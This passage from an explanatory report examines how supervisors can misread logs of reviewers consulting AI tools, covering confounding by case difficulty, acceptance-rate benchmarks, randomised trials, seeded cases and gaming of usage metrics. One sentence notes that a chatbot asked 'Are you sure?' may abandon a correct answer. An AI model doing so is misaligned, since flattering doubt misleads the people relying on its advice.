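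In this invented example, reviewers handle 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. On easy cases they are right 90% of the time without consulting the AI tool and 92% of the time when they consult it. On hard cases the figures are 50% and 60%.

| | Asked | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 9.2 of 10 right (92%) | 81 of 90 right (90%) |
| Hard cases | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 10 of 20 right (50%) |
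| All cases | 57.2 of 90 right (64%) | 91 of 110 right (83%) |

Asking the tool helped with both hard and easy cases. Queried cases still come out 19 points worse in the bottom row, mostly because they tended to be the hard ones, while the cases reviewers didn't ask about tended to be easy.

Rankings of staff have the same problem. Suppose two GPs have exactly the skills and habits in the table, but one sees 150 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and the other sees 50 easy and 150 hard. The first makes 55 queries and gets 82% of her cases right. The second makes 125 queries and gets 66% right. A manager could conclude that the second GP depends on the chatbot because she is weak, when the two GPs differ only in their mix of easy and hard cases.

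*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that associate harder tasks with stronger over-reliance on AI. So a reviewer who accepts more wrong advice than her colleagues may have had harder cases.

Comparing cases of similar difficulty helps, provided the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision to ask. A GP practice might use the patient's age and symptoms, and a software team the size of the change. But a GP knows things about her patients that these categories leave out, and within any category she will probably ask about the patients who puzzle her most, which can make the log understate the benefit of asking. If conscientious reviewers ask more and would have made fewer errors anyway, the log will instead overstate it.

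### What to compare an acceptance rate with

Supervisors may also want to know how often reviewers accept the tool's advice. As *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes, there is no agreed rate that counts as correct. The three radiologists in the eye-tracking study show why it helps to split the rate into right and wrong advice:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
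| Accepted the AI's output, all cases | 71% | 95% | 77% |
| Accepted it when the AI correctly marked an abnormality | 83% | 99% | 85% |
| Accepted it when the AI raised a false alarm | 8% | 67% | 8% |

The overall rates suggest only that the second radiologist agreed with the AI more often. The separate rates show that this radiologist missed fewer of the abnormalities the AI had found but also accepted most of its false alarms.

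The benchmark must come from comparable cases. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI checks computer-generated advertising videos and people accept or reject its findings. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about errors in how a video showed the product. In a separate test, only 26 of the AI's 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. The difference between the two rates does not establish that reviewers accepted at least 29 wrong findings in every 100, because the cases in the test may not be comparable to those the reviewers saw.

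But the two figures come from different videos. The 75% comes from 120 adverts in which the AI flagged 70% of the scenes. The 0.46 comes from 120 scenes in other adverts, and the AI flagged 47% of those scenes. Precision depends on how many scenes are defective, because an AI that checks mostly bad scenes has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The figures also count different things, since a flagged scene can contain more than one finding.

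In the separate test, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 clean ones. If it performed equally well on the 120 adverts, a flag rate of 70% would mean that about 65% of the scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Accepting 75% of the flags would then be slightly too few.

Another figure suggests instead that too many of the AI's flags were accepted. Two people who reviewed 60 of the 120 adverts without seeing the AI's findings marked the product as wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. If only 26% of all the scenes were defective, at most 37% of the flags could have been right, and accepting 75% would be far too high. But these two people may have missed many defects. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for the 120 adverts, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. To find out, they would need people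 who had not seen the AI's output to label a random sample of the same scenes.

A change in the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become less willing to question it.

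Later scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared a real clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan, and doctors would not have chosen them at random.

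### Designs that can show cause and effect

To find out whether asking improves its reviews, a practice has to collect more than queries. The simplest addition is the reviewer's own judgement, saved with a time stamp before she sees the tool's answer. Once the practice knows the correct answers, it can count how often reviewers switched to right and to wrong advice, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did. But some reviewers would have changed their minds on a second look without any advice. Most of this evidence also comes from novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

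Random assignment deals with confounding because chance, rather than difficulty, decides which cases get the tool. In the example of 200 invented cases above, the practice could switch the chatbot off for a random half. Reviewers would get 70% of cases right without it and 74.1% right when they could ask as usual. They consult it on 45% of cases when it is available, so the 4.1-point difference means that asking raises accuracy on those cases by about 9 points.

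The practice could instead require a query on a random half of cases. Accuracy would be 76% in that half and 74.1% in the other, an average gain of about 3.5 points on the additional cases queried. This experiment would measure the benefit of the queries reviewers skip, while the first measures the benefit of those they already choose to make. The benefit of skipped queries is harder to detect, and a good chance of finding it would require roughly 8,000 cases in each group, compared with about 1,900 for the first experiment.

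The practice could likewise randomise whether reviewers judge a case before or after asking the AI. But if reviewers work both with and without AI, their experience in one condition could affect the other. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) checked for this in a trial in which pathologists read cases under both conditions. When the researchers counted only the first reading of each case, AI still raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about two and a half, much as in the full trial, so seeing the cases twice explained little of the benefit.

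A supervisor can place cases with known answers, called seeded cases, in the ordinary queue. These show how often reviewers are right and, if the tool's advice is wrong on some of them, whether reviewers notice. Planted-error trials such as the one in Pakistan use the same principle, but their participants know they are in a study. Seeding works better for X-rays, accounts and code changes than for appointments with patients, and someone must remove each seeded case before anyone acts on it.

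A few seeded cases give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. If the GP gets 16 of 20 right, her true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A practice would learn more by pooling the results across its staff.

Blinded re-review works on real cases. A second expert examines a random sample, including cases where nobody asked the tool, without seeing the first decision or the AI's output. A checker who could see the AI's output might just confirm the first result. One of the advertising reviewers marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the AI's findings on screen, but in 19% of the same scenes two weeks later with the findings hidden.

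The checker may also become less attentive over time. In three successive batches of 20 adverts with the findings hidden, this reviewer's median time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then 1.5, and the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% to 21% and then 12%. Short sessions and a random order would keep such a decline from distorting the comparison between reviewers.

Re-review is more informative if the experts grade the advice as well as the decision, as they did for red alerts in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. A supervisor can then distinguish a clinician who ignored a good warning from one who rightly dismissed a bad one.

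With results like these, a practice could test whether its query log predicts errors. It might check whether decisions made within a minute of an answer contain more errors than slower decisions of similar difficulty, and then see whether the pattern holds in the next few hundred cases. Until a signal passes such a test, a supervisor can use it to choose which reviews to examine, but not to conclude that they were poor.

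### When reviewers know the log is a score

Even a signal that predicts errors may stop predicting them once people's reputations depend on it. Recent examples come from technology companies that measured how much AI their employees used, often by counting tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads or writes. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that executives promoted high token use as a sign of a strong employee, and that Meta held an internal competition that rewarded it.

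An unofficial leaderboard at Amazon, Kirorank, ranked employees by their AI use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes reports that employees ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, and one said they did so after managers told them they weren't using AI enough (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*).

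These employees were inflating a count of AI use, not faking the review of a patient or a set of accounts. But a reviewer could game most query metrics with even less effort. If the practice scored the GP on sources opened, she could click every link. If it scored her on follow-up questions, she could end each chat with "Are you sure?", which might lead the chatbot to change a correct answer. If it rewarded her for changing her mind, she could record a careless first judgement and then correct it.

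Scoring can also lead people to ask questions outside the logged system. A GP who thinks her supervisor will see frequent queries as a sign of ignorance may ask on her own phone, as many of the German trainees already did. The log would then omit the doubts a supervisor would most want to know about.

Amazon has kept its usage figures but changed how managers should use them. According to Osmonbekov, the company called token counts "deeply flawed" as a measure of productivity in an October 2026 memo, but said that usage measures correlate well with useful output. It encouraged managers to ask why the lightest users rarely use AI and to check whether the heaviest users produce more. It also told engineers to report when AI doesn't help, and said that doing so was not a failing.

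A medical practice could likewise treat its log as a reason to ask the GP about a case before drawing any conclusion about her. It could then judge the quality of her reviews by blinded re-review, which is harder to game because she doesn't know which cases the second expert will see. Seeded cases offer the same protection only while they look real, because reviewers who learn to recognise them may take extra care over those cases alone.
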